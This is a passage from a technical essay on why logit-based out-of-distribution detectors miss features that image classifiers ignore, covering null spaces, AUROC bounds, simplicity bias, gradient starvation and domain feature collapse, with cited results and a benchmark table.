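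When h = (c, s), the red square sits at (1, −1) and the training pictures at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Its distance to the nearest of them is 2, which is easy to detect. The last layer removes this difference because of a basic fact of linear algebra. If W is the matrix of last-layer weights, its null space consists of the directions v for which Wv = 0. Moving the representation along such a direction leaves every logit unchanged, however large the move:

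W(h + λv) + b = Wh + λWv + b = Wh + b.

Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, observe that any layer with more inputs than outputs has directions in which its input can change without affecting its output. A ResNet-18 with 512 units and ten classes has at least 502 independent directions of this kind, and an EfficientNet-B0 with 1,280 units and a thousand classes has at least 280. Cook and colleagues describe the effect as the reverse of the usual adversarial example, because a large change along these directions leaves the output unchanged.

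They also extend the claim to deeper layers, stating that if an input's hidden activations fall in a later layer's null space, adding that input to any picture leaves the output unchanged. This does not hold in general, because once the network has applied a nonlinear function, the hidden activations of two pictures added together generally differ from the sum of each picture's activations. The argument is exact only for changes made directly to the values that enter a given layer.

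Several detectors use information that the last layer discards. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) compare two such scores on a network trained on ImageNet-1K. Null space analysis measures how much of a representation's length lies in the directions that affect the logits. On photographs of textures, its AUROC was 0.955, higher than any logit-based score they tested. The residual score measures how far a representation lies from the principal space, the few directions in which the training representations vary most. It did even better on textures, but both scores did worse on photographs of plants and animals. Wang and colleagues suggest that these photographs require fine distinctions between classes, which neither score uses.

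The residual score detects the red square but null space analysis does not, although both use a representation that contains its shape. The red square's representation, (1, −1), has length √2, and the part that affects the logits has length 1, so null space analysis gives it a score of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The red circle, at (1, 1), has the same two lengths and so gets the same score. The training data vary only along the line through (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so their residual is zero, whereas the red square's is √2.

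*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) splits the representation into a component along the predicted class's weight vector and a remainder at right angles to it. It uses the remainder's direction instead of its length, measuring the cosine between the remainder and the average remainder of that class's training examples. The cosine is 1 for the red circle and −1 for the red square. *CORE* puts this measure and the energy score on a common scale, then adds them.

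Across five combinations of network and training set, CORE had an average AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.810 for the maximum logit, the best of the logit-based scores. Most of the error remained. The gain also overstates what the logits miss, because the remainder is at right angles to only one weight vector, and the other classes' logits still depend on parts of it. Only the part of a feature vector in the null space of the whole matrix W has no effect on a logit-based score.

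If the encoder has discarded the feature, a detector has to use an earlier layer. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing* recommends this for object detectors, networks that locate and classify several objects in one picture. It defines a "task boundary", the point where the layers built only for the known classes begin, and argues that later layers need not preserve what distinguishes an unknown object. Its out-of-distribution detector therefore uses the deepest layer before that boundary, as a compromise, because the method also needs a deep layer for its score.

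### Whether gradients break the tie

ODIN does not satisfy the first premise as stated, because it uses gradients to nudge the input and then computes its score from the nudged input's logits. Whether this helps ODIN detect the shift depends on how completely the network ignores the feature.

If the logits are (3c, −3c) for every value of s, the nudge does not help distinguish the red circle from the red square. The slope with respect to shape is zero for both inputs, and the slope with respect to colour is the same for both because it depends only on c. ODIN therefore moves both inputs from c = 1 to c = 1 + ε, and their scores remain equal.

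This reasoning treats colour and shape as the input values themselves. In a photograph the input values are pixels, so the tie also requires that changing the pixels shifts the colour feature equally easily in both pictures. A square that covers more pixels than the circle could break the tie.

Inputs that merely share a representation may have different gradients. By the chain rule,

∇_x log S = J(x)ᵀ ∇_h log S,

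where J(x), the Jacobian, is a table of how strongly each unit in h responds to each input value near x. The slopes with respect to h tie whenever the representations tie, but the Jacobians need not. Two inputs can arrive at the same point in the representation from regions where the encoder responds quite differently to small changes.

Suppose an ID and an OOD input share a representation and both have an MSP of 0.9. If the absolute slopes of the log score add up to 40 for the ID input and 10 for the OOD input, a perturbation of ε = 0.0014 raises their log scores by about 0.056 and 0.014. The scores become 0.952 and 0.913, so the ID input correctly scores higher. If the slopes were reversed, the OOD input would score higher.

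Liang and colleagues found larger gradients for ID images than for OOD images with the same softmax score. Since many different representations produce the same score, this result shows that gradients can add information to the score, but not that they can separate ID and OOD images whose features overlap.

Gradients with respect to the network's weights are a separate matter. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, introduced GradNorm, which measures how strongly the last layer's weights would change if training pushed the output towards equal probabilities for all classes. On a network trained on ImageNet-1K, it lowered average FPR@95 from 71.0% with energy to 54.7%. It may seem to draw on a new source of information, but the score reduces to

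S_GradNorm(x) = (1/T) · Σ_i |h_i| · Σ_k |1/C − p_k|,

where C is the number of classes and p_k is the probability of class k. Everything in this formula comes from the representation and the output, so inputs that share a representation tie on GradNorm too.

Igoe, Chung and colleagues used this decomposition in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (2022) to test whether the gradient matters. On six pairings of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and house-number photographs, GradNorm had an average AUROC of 0.906, while the output term alone, which requires no gradient, had 0.935. The difference is small compared with the variation between pairings, but the results give no sign that the gradient added anything the output lacked.

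Gradients with respect to earlier weights also depend on earlier activations, so they can differ even when two inputs have the same final representation. When Huang and colleagues included the weights of all layers, FPR@95 rose to 69.4%, so the extra information did not help in the form they used.

### Near-ties and the best possible AUROC

A trained network may still depend slightly on a feature it mostly ignores, and how much this helps the detector depends on how much familiar inputs vary. Suppose the colour network's logits are 3c + 0.1s and its negative. The top logit is then 3.1 for a red circle and 2.9 for a red square. If every familiar picture has a colour of exactly 1 or −1, a threshold of 3 separates the two perfectly and AUROC is 1. If the colour instead varies from picture to picture, so that the top logits in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4,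 the two groups overlap by about 80% and AUROC falls to 0.64.

Total variation distance makes this precise. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they do not overlap at all. Let d be the distance between the distributions of ID and OOD representations. For any threshold, "the detector accepts the input" is one such event, so

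TPR − FPR ≤ d,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) uses the same inequality to set limits on software that tries to recognise machine-written text.

The bound on AUROC follows by adding up the area under the curve. At a false positive rate of u, the true positive rate can be at most u + d, and it can never exceed 1. Therefore

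AUROC ≤ ∫₀^(1−d) (u + d) du + ∫_(1−d)^1 1 du
= (1 − d)²/2 + d(1 − d) + d
= 1/2 + d − d²/2.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves this for any detector and any two distributions. AUROC can be at most 0.68 when d = 0.2 and at most 0.875 when d = 0.5. The first inequality also limits FPR@95, because a detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs must accept at least 95% − d of OOD inputs, which is 75% when d = 0.2.

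The ceiling applies to every score computed from the representation, including all logit-based scores. Any event defined by the score is also an event defined by the representation, so further processing cannot increase the distance between the two groups. Only information from outside the representation, such as an input gradient or an earlier layer, can raise the ceiling.

When d = 0, no such detector can beat chance. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) illustrates this extreme case with scores pooled over 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. AUROC was 0.955 when the shift corrupted the images, but exactly 0.500 when it changed only the labels. The second result was inevitable because the detector had no access to the labels.

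The formula gives an upper limit on AUROC that even the best detector may not reach. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) states that the best possible detector's AUROC equals this limit, but that is true only for some pairs of distributions. In the example with the leak, suppose the OOD inputs are red squares and blue circles in equal numbers, and the representation is the single number 3c + 0.1s. Then d is about 0.197 and the upper limit is 0.68, but the best achievable AUROC is 0.64.

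A low AUROC also does not show that d is small. If the representation is (c, s), with no variation in colour, then red squares and blue circles never share a representation with a training picture, so d = 1. But if the last layer ignores s, every logit-based score has an AUROC of 0.5. A high AUROC is more informative, because an AUROC of 0.9 requires d to be at least 0.55.

### When a tie does harm

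Ignoring a feature is often the right behavior for a classifier. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) counts ignoring task-irrelevant features among the strengths of such networks, even though it makes their uncertainty harder to measure. Li and colleagues go further and see a conflict between the aims of classification and detection. Engineers design architectures and training procedures to keep predictions stable under harmless changes, such as an object moving to another part of the picture, so using those predictions to detect harmless changes works against the design.

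Whether the mixed network is wrong to give the red square equal logits for A and B depends on what those labels mean. Suppose someone sorted the pictures by colour, and all the red objects happened to be circles. A red square then belongs in A, and the colour network is right to put it there with high confidence. This covariate shift does no harm to the colour network. The mixed network would do worse, since its logits are tied even though the right label is clear.

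The red square has the colour of A and the shape of B, and the training pictures don't show which feature determines the label. The colour network still assigns it to A with a probability of 0.9975. If the person who defined the labels meant shape, that answer is wrong, and the detector doesn't flag it. Equal probabilities for A and B would better reflect the ambiguity, and a flag would let a person decide the label.

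The red square might also belong to a new class that is neither A nor B. Both available answers are then wrong, and the detector misses a semantic shift because the scores are tied, as happened when the car-and-truck network classified dogs as trucks. The colour network's logits are 3 and −3 under all three interpretations, so no score computed from them can distinguish justified confidence from mistaken confidence.

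## Why a trained network may depend on a single feature

The colour network and the mixed network classify red circles and blue squares equally well, so something in the training procedure other than fit to the data must determine which one is learned. Experiments since 2020 suggest that training often produces the network that relies on the simplest predictive feature, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

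*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "shortcut" for a model's reliance on a feature that correlates with the label but is irrelevant to the intended task. For example, a classifier might separate land birds from water birds by the background. If the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the relevant feature and relying on the bird would be the shortcut. A logit-based detector misses changes in features the network ignores, whether or not the network relies on the intended feature.

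### Slabs, digits and shuffled features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using only that feature. In their "linear" coordinate, one class lies between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1, so one piece is enough. In a "k-slab" coordinate, the two classes alternate in k separate bands, so the boundary needs k − 1 pieces.

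They combined these coordinates into 50-dimensional inputs. One dataset has a linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates, each of which determines the label on its own. Another has one five-slab coordinate and 49 seven-slab coordinates. In a third dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, each image has a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck, so either half of the image is enough to predict the label.

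To find out which features a network relies on, the researchers shuffled one feature at a time, replacing it in each test input with the same feature from a randomly chosen input. The shuffled feature then carries no information about the label. If performance falls to chance, the network was relying on that feature. If the distribution of the logits stays the same, the network was ignoring it. The AUC in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve for telling the two classes apart, not for detecting OOD inputs, and chance is 0.5.

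| Simplest feature | Other features | AUC, simplest shuffled | AUC, others shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear coordinate | 49 five-slab coordinates | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Five-slab coordinate | 49 seven-slab coordinates | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Digit (ResNet-50) | Car or truck | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The networks relied on the simplest feature alone, even when the researchers increased the number of complex features to 249. They ignored the five-slab coordinate in one dataset and relied on it in the other, so their choice depends on how simple a feature is compared with its alternatives. GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, could also learn the photographs, reaching 95.4% accuracy on cars and trucks without the digits. The appendix to *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* repeats the image test with four convolutional networks and three pairings of digits and objects. AUC was always 1.00 with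 the objects shuffled and between 0.50 and 0.54 with the digits shuffled.

A network may depend on a simple feature even when more complex features would allow higher accuracy. In a further test, 10% of the values in the linear coordinate carried no information about the label, which limited that coordinate to 95% accuracy, while each seven-slab coordinate still allowed 100%. Six fully connected networks reached test accuracies between 94.0% and 94.9%. Shuffling every slab coordinate barely changed their accuracy, but shuffling the linear coordinate reduced it to 50%. The same architectures reached about 100% when the linear coordinate was absent. None of the 180 combinations of training settings tried made the networks use the slabs.

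Shah and colleagues argue that a network should be confident only when all the predictive features agree. They shuffled the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR, which made the complex features contradict the simple one in about half the images (a zero above a truck, for example). Their networks remained just as confident, and the distribution of logits was practically unchanged. They conclude that detectors based on softmax probabilities or logits, including MSP and ODIN, may fail for this reason. They inferred this from the logits and did not test a detector, but identical logit distributions would give MSP, maximum-logit and energy detectors an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting the contradictory images.

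### Theorems for networks with one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues also prove that a small network learns to rely on the simple feature. Their theorem makes the following assumptions.

- Each input has d coordinates. One equals the label, +1 or −1. One is a three-slab coordinate, which is 0 for one class and randomly +1 or −1 for the other. The rest are Gaussian noise.
- The network has a single hidden layer of k rectified linear units, and d is large compared with √k log k. Training starts from small random weights and adjusts only the weights into the hidden layer.
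- Training uses the hinge loss, which falls to zero once an example is correct by a margin of 1. It takes a small number of gradient steps on large batches, with at least on the order of d² examples in total.

Under these conditions, the test error approaches zero with high probability as d grows, and the weights on the linear coordinate end up roughly √d times as large as those on the slab coordinate. The slab weights stay near their small starting values but do not reach zero, so the theorem gives only a near-tie in the logits.

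The proof also explains why the slab weights grow more slowly than the linear weights. Every example pushes a given hidden unit's linear weight in the same direction. The slab coordinate is +1 as often as −1 within its class, so the pushes on the slab weight almost cancel as long as that weight is small.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, cover a much broader family of datasets. They require the coordinates to be independent within each class, and exactly one coordinate to separate the classes with a single threshold. They prove that if training converges, the output of an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer depends only on that coordinate. Changing the other coordinates then does not change the logits, as the argument about ignored features requires. But real networks have finite width and many layers, and the features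 of a photograph are seldom independent within a class.

### How an early feature starves the others

Most classifiers are trained with the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a low probability on the correct label. For each example, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap between two logits is one minus the probability that the network gives the correct label. At the start of training, that probability is about 0.5, so the gradient is also about 0.5. Once colour alone has raised the probability to 0.9975, as in the colour network, the gradient is 0.0025, about 200 times smaller. Shape still predicts the label, but learning it would barely reduce the remaining error. This effect is called gradient starvation.

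Suppose the gap between the logits is a weighted sum of colour and shape, where colour takes the values ±3, shape takes the values ±1, and both weights start at zero. Each training step changes the colour weight three times as much as the shape weight, and each unit of colour weight moves the gap three times as far as a unit of shape weight. Colour therefore contributes nine times as much to the gap as shape does. When the gap for a red circle reaches 6, colour supplies 5.4 and shape 0.6, whereas shape would have had to supply all 6 without colour.

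On a red square, colour and shape change the gap in opposite directions, so the gap is 5.4 − 0.6 = 4.8 and MSP is 0.992, compared with 0.9975 for a red circle. If colour and shape had the same range, as in the mixed network, each would contribute 3 to the gap, and the red square would get an MSP of 0.5.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* coined the term "gradient starvation" in 2018 for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines it more generally, as a case where making one feature stronger reduces the trained network's response to another. Its main theorem shows that strengthening the stronger of two features always reduces the response to the weaker one if their learning dynamics are coupled, the problem has two classes, and the network is so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights. The theorem does not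 show that the response falls to zero, and Morwani and colleagues object that its conditions are hard to interpret.

*Gradient Starvation* describes an experiment in which a small change to the data led a network to depend on a single feature. The network, which had 500 hidden units, learned to separate two interlocking groups of points in a plane. At first no straight line could separate the groups, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. The researchers then moved the groups slightly apart, which opened a straight gap of 0.1 between them. The network now used only the horizontal axis, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, dropout, batch normalisation and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

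Starvation explains why later features stay weak, but it doesn't fully explain why networks learn simple features first. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes another explanation, in which activation functions such as the rectified linear unit bias even untrained networks towards simple functions. In the appendix to *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, however, networks ignored the slabs with all four activation functions and all three optimisers tested. The initial weights did matter. A network that started with weights already trained on the slabs learned to use the linear coordinate as well, but still relied on the slabs to some extent. One that started halfway between those weights and random ones ended up using only the linear coordinate. The two explanations are compatible, since a bias in the untrained network could determine which feature fits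 the labels first, and starvation could then hold back the others.

### When reliance switches to the shortcut

In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Hongmin Li (2026) studies a linear classifier with two inputs. The invariant coordinate, Z, has the same relationship to the label in every data source, while the shortcut coordinate, S, agrees with the label more often in some sources than in others. Both take only the values +1 and −1, so neither is simpler, and the model isolates the effect of how well each predicts the label.

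If Z always equals the label and S correlates with the label in training, the classifier gives S some weight but gives Z more, and it makes no errors on any source. A correlation between a shortcut and the label is therefore not enough to make the classifier follow the shortcut.

When Z is sometimes wrong, the classifier relies on S instead if S agrees with the training labels more often. In Li's numerical example, Z is right 77.5% of the time and S 90%, so the classifier predicts whatever S indicates. Following S can reduce errors in some new sources and increase them in others. In a source where S is right 85% of the time, the error rate is 15%, compared with 22.5% from following Z. Where S is right only 35% of the time, the error rate is 65%.

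However, a classifier whose predicted label depends only on S can still use Z to set its confidence. With these rates and no penalty on large weights, the best-fitting classifier gives its predicted label a probability of 0.97 when Z and S agree and 0.72 when they disagree, so a softmax score would reflect the conflict. A test that only counts changed predictions can therefore overstate how much a detector misses.

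Unlike the networks with the noisy linear feature, Hongmin Li's classifier never prefers the less accurate coordinate. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) accounts for both simplicity and accuracy by treating learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total for a rule is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus the extra bits needed for each example because its predictions are imperfect. Suppose a rule based on shape takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a rule based on colour, but saves 0.1 bits per example. The shape rule then needs fewer bits in total once there are more than 10,000 examples.

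If colour already predicts every label, though, shape cannot improve the predictions, and no amount of data justifies the added complexity of learning it. The same is true in MNIST-CIFAR. When Marty and colleagues tested this account on coloured digits, the networks switched features in the order it predicts. More data did not always help, because with enough of it networks could also learn complex watermarks that identified the data source and would be useless on data from a new source.

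### Ensembles and adversarial training

An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights, could help if the networks relied on different features. In the appendix to *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, it did help when all the features were equally simple. The networks learned different five-slab coordinates, and averaging ten of them raised accuracy from about 75% to about 95%. When the data also contained a simpler but noisy linear coordinate, every network relied on it and they all misclassified the same inputs, so accuracy stayed at 75% with three, five or ten networks.

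In the bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) varied how hard the shortcut was to learn. The images show digits on photographic backgrounds, and each digit class has its own set of N backgrounds. When N is small, a network can easily memorise which backgrounds belong to which digit. At test time, Hidayat reassigned the backgrounds to the wrong digits. The table gives the accuracy of a small LeNet-style convolutional network on these images.

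| Backgrounds per class | One network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| 32 or more | Above 91% | Little further gain |

With eight backgrounds per class, averaging reduced the share of predictions that matched the background instead of the digit from 26.9% to 16.3%. With the smallest values of N, that share was close to 100% and averaging made no difference. This agrees with Shah and colleagues' result, because averaging can only cancel a reliance that the networks don't share.

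The benefit of averaging also depended on the loss. The figures in the table come from training with squared error. With cross-entropy and eight backgrounds, accuracy was about 38% for one network and 37% for eight. Larger networks also relied on the shortcut. In the same setting, two bigger architectures had accuracies of only 13.0% and 26.6%, perhaps because they could memorise more backgrounds. A synthetic test with small networks doesn't establish how ensembles of large models behave, but it suggests that averaging won't help much when the shortcut is easy to learn.

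Adversarial training adds inputs slightly altered to cause mistakes. It can push a network to use more features, because an attacker then has to change all of them, but it may not make the network use the more complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* tests adversarial training on inputs with ten five-slab and ten seven-slab coordinates. Networks became more robust by combining several of the simpler five-slab coordinates, but they still ignored the seven-slab ones. When the alterations were so large that only a network using both kinds could withstand them, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

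### Features that stay in the representation

A feature that doesn't affect the logits may still be present in the representation, where some detectors could use it. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), which used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of birds have the matching background. The paper reports accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird type and background the network classifies least accurately.

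A ResNet-50 scored 73.8% on that measure. On plain grey backgrounds it scored 93.7%, so it could still recognise the birds. Even a network that had never seen a mismatched background during training scored 94% on grey, but only 38.4% on the original images. The researchers then refitted only the last layer, using a small set in which background and bird were unrelated. In their main benchmark, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%.

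The logits on Waterbirds were also close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. Both parts therefore influenced the output, but the bird's logits tracked the total more closely. The Waterbirds network is more like the mixed network than the colour network, and a mismatched background can still lower its confidence.

Much of the information about birds came from earlier training, however. The ResNet-50 had learned from ImageNet, and refitting its last layer without first training the network on Waterbirds gave 88.7%. When the encoder started from random weights, refitting reached only 53.9%. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, so a shortage of data may partly explain the low figure.

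Kirichenko and colleagues avoided this complication by training networks from scratch on images much like Shah and colleagues', with a zero or one above a harder object. When the zero or one predicted every training label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. They then fitted a new last layer to test whether the harder object was still in the representation. As a control, they did the same with an encoder trained only on the zeros and ones. When the harder object was another digit, the new layer reached 99%, compared with about 92% for the control. When it was a car or truck, the new layer did no better than the control's 61.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Shah and colleagues based their claim on the images with cars and trucks, and for these there is little sign that the encoder learned the harder object at all.

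When the digit predicted 99% of the labels instead of all of them, the new layer recovered cars and trucks almost as well as a network trained on them alone. Gradient starvation could explain this. A network that relies on the digit is confidently wrong on the remaining 1%, so those examples keep contributing to the gradient at nearly full strength.

*Freeze then Train* (2022) finds that ordinary training learns the intended feature well only if that feature is much less noisy than the shortcut. Otherwise, training can leave the representation worse than it was after pretraining. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) studied which layers are responsible for the error shortcuts cause in four architectures, including a small vision transformer. They trained pairs of networks that shared some layers, one on clean data and one on data with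 a shortcut, and measured how much of the extra error came from the shared layers. No single block of layers accounted for all of it. Shallow layers mostly added the shortcut, while deeper layers mostly lost the intended features, which refitting the last layer cannot restore.

Even successful decoding can be misleading, because a linear classifier can read a feature out of a sufficiently rich representation even if the network's weights are random. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) makes this point and reports tests on six pretrained vision transformers. The features had more structure than they would in a random network, but they did not dominate the representation, so a detector without labels could still miss them.

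Researchers who make synthetic images know every feature in them, can make two features equally predictive, and can shuffle one without changing the other. Experiments with these images prove that standard architectures can rely entirely on one feature, but they cannot show how often this happens, because ordinary photographs rarely contain a simple feature that predicts every label, and it is hardly possible to shuffle an animal's shape without changing its texture. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that researchers had applied earlier measures of simplicity bias mainly to small networks with few inputs.

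Morwani and colleagues searched for the part of the input that a trained network uses, in a setting closer to ordinary photographs. On ImageNet, they found a 150-dimensional subspace that largely determined the prediction. Swapping in another input's values within that subspace changed 99.8% of predictions, while swapping everything else changed only 13%. Swapping everything else also moved the logits, but only about an eighth as much. The network therefore mostly ignored the rest of the input on natural images, but not completely.

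## Features that never vary in the training data

A network can also ignore a feature because it is the same in every training image, even when no simpler feature is available. Suppose every red circle and blue square in the training set sits on white paper. The paper can't help the network tell the two classes apart, because both share it. Similarly, a classifier of colon tissue trains only on microscope images of stained slices, and the features that make them look like stained slices don't help identify the type of tissue. If the network learns only what separates the types, a logit-based detector may accept a handwritten digit as tissue.

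Training gives a network no reason to learn a feature that never varies, and little reason to forget one it already responds to. Let m be 1 for white paper and −1 for black, and let the gap between the logits for A and B be 6c + wm + b, where c is colour, w is the weight on the paper and b is a constant. In the training set m is always 1, so only the sum w + b matters. With equal numbers of circles and squares, training pushes that sum towards zero, because any other value would favour one class. Each training step changes w and b by the same amount, so if w starts at 0.2 and b at 0, they end at 0.1 and −0.1.

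On black paper, the gap is then 5.8 for a red circle instead of 6, and −6.2 for a blue square instead of −6. MSP falls from 0.9975 to 0.9970 for the circle and rises to 0.9980 for the square. The black paper slightly changes the output, but it raises the score as often as it lowers it. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would gradually remove even this small effect.

### Mutual information and the information bottleneck

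Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that training on a single domain, such as X-rays or satellite images, removes these features from the representation altogether. They state the claim in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B).

Here H(A), the entropy of A, is the average number of bits needed to state its value, and H(A | B) is the average number still needed by someone who knows B. Four equally common tissue types have an entropy of 2 bits. A perfect test for tissue type has 2 bits of mutual information with it, while a coin toss has none, because mutual information is zero exactly when two quantities are independent.

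The information bottleneck is a principle for choosing a representation. As Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, a good representation h should say as much as possible about the label y and as little as possible about the rest of the input x. Yang and colleagues write this as a loss to minimise,

L = I(x; h) − β I(h; y),

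where β sets how much the label counts against brevity. Their theorem makes four assumptions.

- The input consists of class features x_y and domain features x_d, which are independent of each other.
- The class features determine the label.
- All training images come from one domain.
- The representation is sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything the input reveals about the label, and no other sufficient representation has a lower loss.

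The representation h therefore holds no information about the domain features x_d, meaning I(x_d; h) = 0. Yang and colleagues call this domain feature collapse.

The proof takes only a few steps in condensed form. All sufficient representations have the same I(h; y), so the loss ranks them by I(x; h) alone. That quantity splits into two parts:

I(x; h) = I(x_y; h) + I(x_d; h | x_y).

The second part is the information h contains about the domain features, given the class features. The first part can't be smaller than I(x; y), because h would then have lost information about the label. A representation that records only the label reaches that minimum and has a second part of zero, so every optimal representation must do the same. Because x_d and x_y are independent, I(x_d; h) can't exceed the second part, so it is also zero.

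For example, suppose a stain comes in two shades that are equally common in every tissue type. A representation that records only the tissue type holds 2 bits of information about the image, and one that also records the shade holds 3. Both hold 2 bits about the label, so including the shade raises the loss by one bit.

### What the theorem leaves open

Domain features are independent of class features by definition, not as a finding about images. The texture of stained cells, for example, may help separate tissue types and also distinguish a slide from a digit. If it does, it is not a domain feature, and the theorem allows the network to keep it. How much of a real domain's appearance is unrelated to class is an empirical question.

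A second gap arises because mutual information depends on the training distribution. If the paper is white in every training picture, its colour has zero entropy and shares no information with any representation, even one that has a unit devoted to paper colour. Yang and colleagues exclude such constants, so their domain features must vary a little within the domain, as the shade of a stain does. The theorem then shows that an ideal representation doesn't respond to that variation, but it doesn't establish how the encoder responds to a digit, whose features lie outside the training range.

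The ideal representation is also an assumption, because ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, which has no term for I(x; h). Yang and colleagues treat it as a variation of the bottleneck loss, following a theory from 2015 to 2017 that networks first fit the labels and then compress the input. Later tests undermined that theory. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy report that the compression phase appeared with activation functions that level off at both ends, but not with rectified linear units. They also explain that in a network without randomness, the true mutual information between input and representation is usually either constant or infinite, whatever the weights. The earlier estimates changed during training because the researchers had rounded activations into bins, and the estimates actually tracked how inputs with the same label clustered. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023), in *To Compress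 or Not to Compress*, also describe the results for supervised networks as inconsistent.

In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured more directly how much information layers discard. They tried to reconstruct small patches of each layer's input from that layer's output in nine ImageNet networks. In seven of the nine, among layers whose filters cover more than one position, the share of variance they recovered fell from about 100% in the first such layer to between 10% and 40% in the last. Stronger decoders recovered more, so these figures are lower bounds. The layers therefore discard a lot, but not everything. However, ImageNet is not a single domain, and the measurement doesn't separate domain features from other features.

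Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice and that they infer I(x_d; h) from detector performance instead of measuring it. They also accept that a representation could contain plenty of domain information that a detector doesn't use.

### Two scores based on distance

Comparing logit-based scores with scores computed from the representation helps to locate the loss. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Mahalanobis score because they considered the softmax output "label-overfitted": it can be confident about any input far from a decision boundary. Their method computes the mean representation μ_c of each training class c and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how representations spread around their class means. The score is

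S_Mah(x) = max_c −(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

the negative squared distance to the closest class mean, measured relative to the usual spread in each direction.

The Mahalanobis score gives the most weight to directions in which the training representations barely vary. If a network responds faintly to a feature that is constant in the training data, that response would lie in such a direction. For example, if the representations have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 0.5 along the first adds 0.25 to the squared distance, while the same shift along the second adds 0.25 / 0.01 = 25.

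The nearest-neighbour score requires no assumption about the shape of the classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) scale every representation to length 1 and use the negative distance to the k-th closest training example as the score. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, it gives a shift of 0.5 the same weight in every direction.

### Eleven single-domain datasets

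To test the theorem, Yang and colleagues assembled Domain Bench, a set of 11 datasets that each cover one kind of image: butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, waste, plant leaves, rocks, kidney tissue and yoga poses. They withheld about a third of the classes in each dataset from training and used them as in-domain OOD inputs. The out-of-domain inputs came from eight unrelated datasets. They repeated the experiment with five random choices of withheld classes.

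They trained three kinds of network. The first was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The second was DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels to extract general image features. The third was a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with a contrastive loss, which draws images of the same class together in the representation. It has no logits, so only the distance scores apply to it.

Yang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so FPR@95 here is the share of ID images a detector wrongly flags at the threshold where it catches 95% of the OOD images. Random guessing still scores 95%. The table shows the results for the ResNet-50 trained to classify colon tissue.

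| OOD inputs | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 3.3% | 3.1% | 16.7% | 12.4% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 36.9% | 75.5% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 38.2% | 41.1% | 27.7% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.8% | 89.1% | 8.7% | 11.9% |
| House numbers | 63.5% | 77.4% | 15.6% | 16.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.9% | 92.1% | 9.0% | 11.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72.4% | 89.3% | 3.1% | 5.0% |
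| Textures | 96.1% | 98.5% | 13.2% | 17.8% |
| Average of the eight | 53.0% | 70.7% | 12.5% | 13.2% |
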